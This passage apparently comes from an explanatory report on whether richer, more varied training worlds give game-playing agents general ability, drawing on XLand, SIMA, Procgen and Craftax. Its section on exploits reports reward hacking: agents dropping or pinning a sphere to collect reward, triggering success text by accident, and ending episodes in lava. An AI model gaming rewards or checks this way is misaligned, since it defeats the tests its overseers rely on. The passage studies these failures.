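| SIMA 2 or SIMA 1 on training games | Yes, and the underlying model changed | Yes, the games were the same |
| Learn2Play Bench, with or without memory | Not more training, since the weights were fixed | Unlikely, the rules were new |

Learn2Play Bench comes closest to ruling out both, but it compares agents with and without memory rather than agents trained in simple and rich worlds. The best evidence that variety helps comes from Procgen and AdA. It supports the claim that, with the same amount of training, more varied worlds help agents handle new worlds of the same kind, which is narrower than the claim about general ability. Comparing agents trained on AdA's smaller and larger sets on the handmade tasks would better test the broader claim.

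A defender of rich worlds could reply that general ability may be nothing more than handling situations that resemble training. If a generator is broad enough, almost anything an agent meets later will resemble something it trained on. The XLand agent's improvised ramp gives this view some support. But the chasm and the tool task show that an agent can fail when a generator leaves out a single kind of situation, even if it produces billions of others.

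### New exploits along with new skills

Each rule or object added to a world can also create a loophole. XLand's test worlds contain 12 objects, which form 66 pairs that might interact unexpectedly. A thirteenth object would add 12 more pairs. A designer can't check every combination by hand, but an agent tries many of them during training.

In one of XLand's handmade tasks, the agent had to stop a sphere from rolling to the bottom of a slope. The agent earned reward whenever it wasn't holding the sphere and the sphere wasn't touching the bottom floor. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward while the sphere was in the air. This trick relied on the same ability to pick things up that helped the agent in other games.

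Success is also harder to check in a rich world. Commercial games rarely expose their internal state, so the SIMA Team's automatic tests check for text on the screen. The team originally counted a task as complete as soon as the right text appeared, but an agent could make it appear by accident. For some tasks, *SIMA 2* now requires the text to stay on the screen for several seconds, or limits what the agent can do after finishing.

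None of this shows that exploits become more common as worlds get richer. Karl Sims's falling creatures needed only a flat surface and gravity, and the hide-and-seek agents exploited the physics of a fairly simple world. To test this, researchers would have to add rules to one world step by step and count the exploits agents found at each step.

More training can remove an exploit or produce one, depending on which behavior earns the most reward. The fifth-generation XLand agent threw the sphere up the slope and often trapped it against a wall with its body, which earned reward for the rest of the episode rather than only briefly. In Craftax-Classic, long training led an agent to end its episodes in lava.
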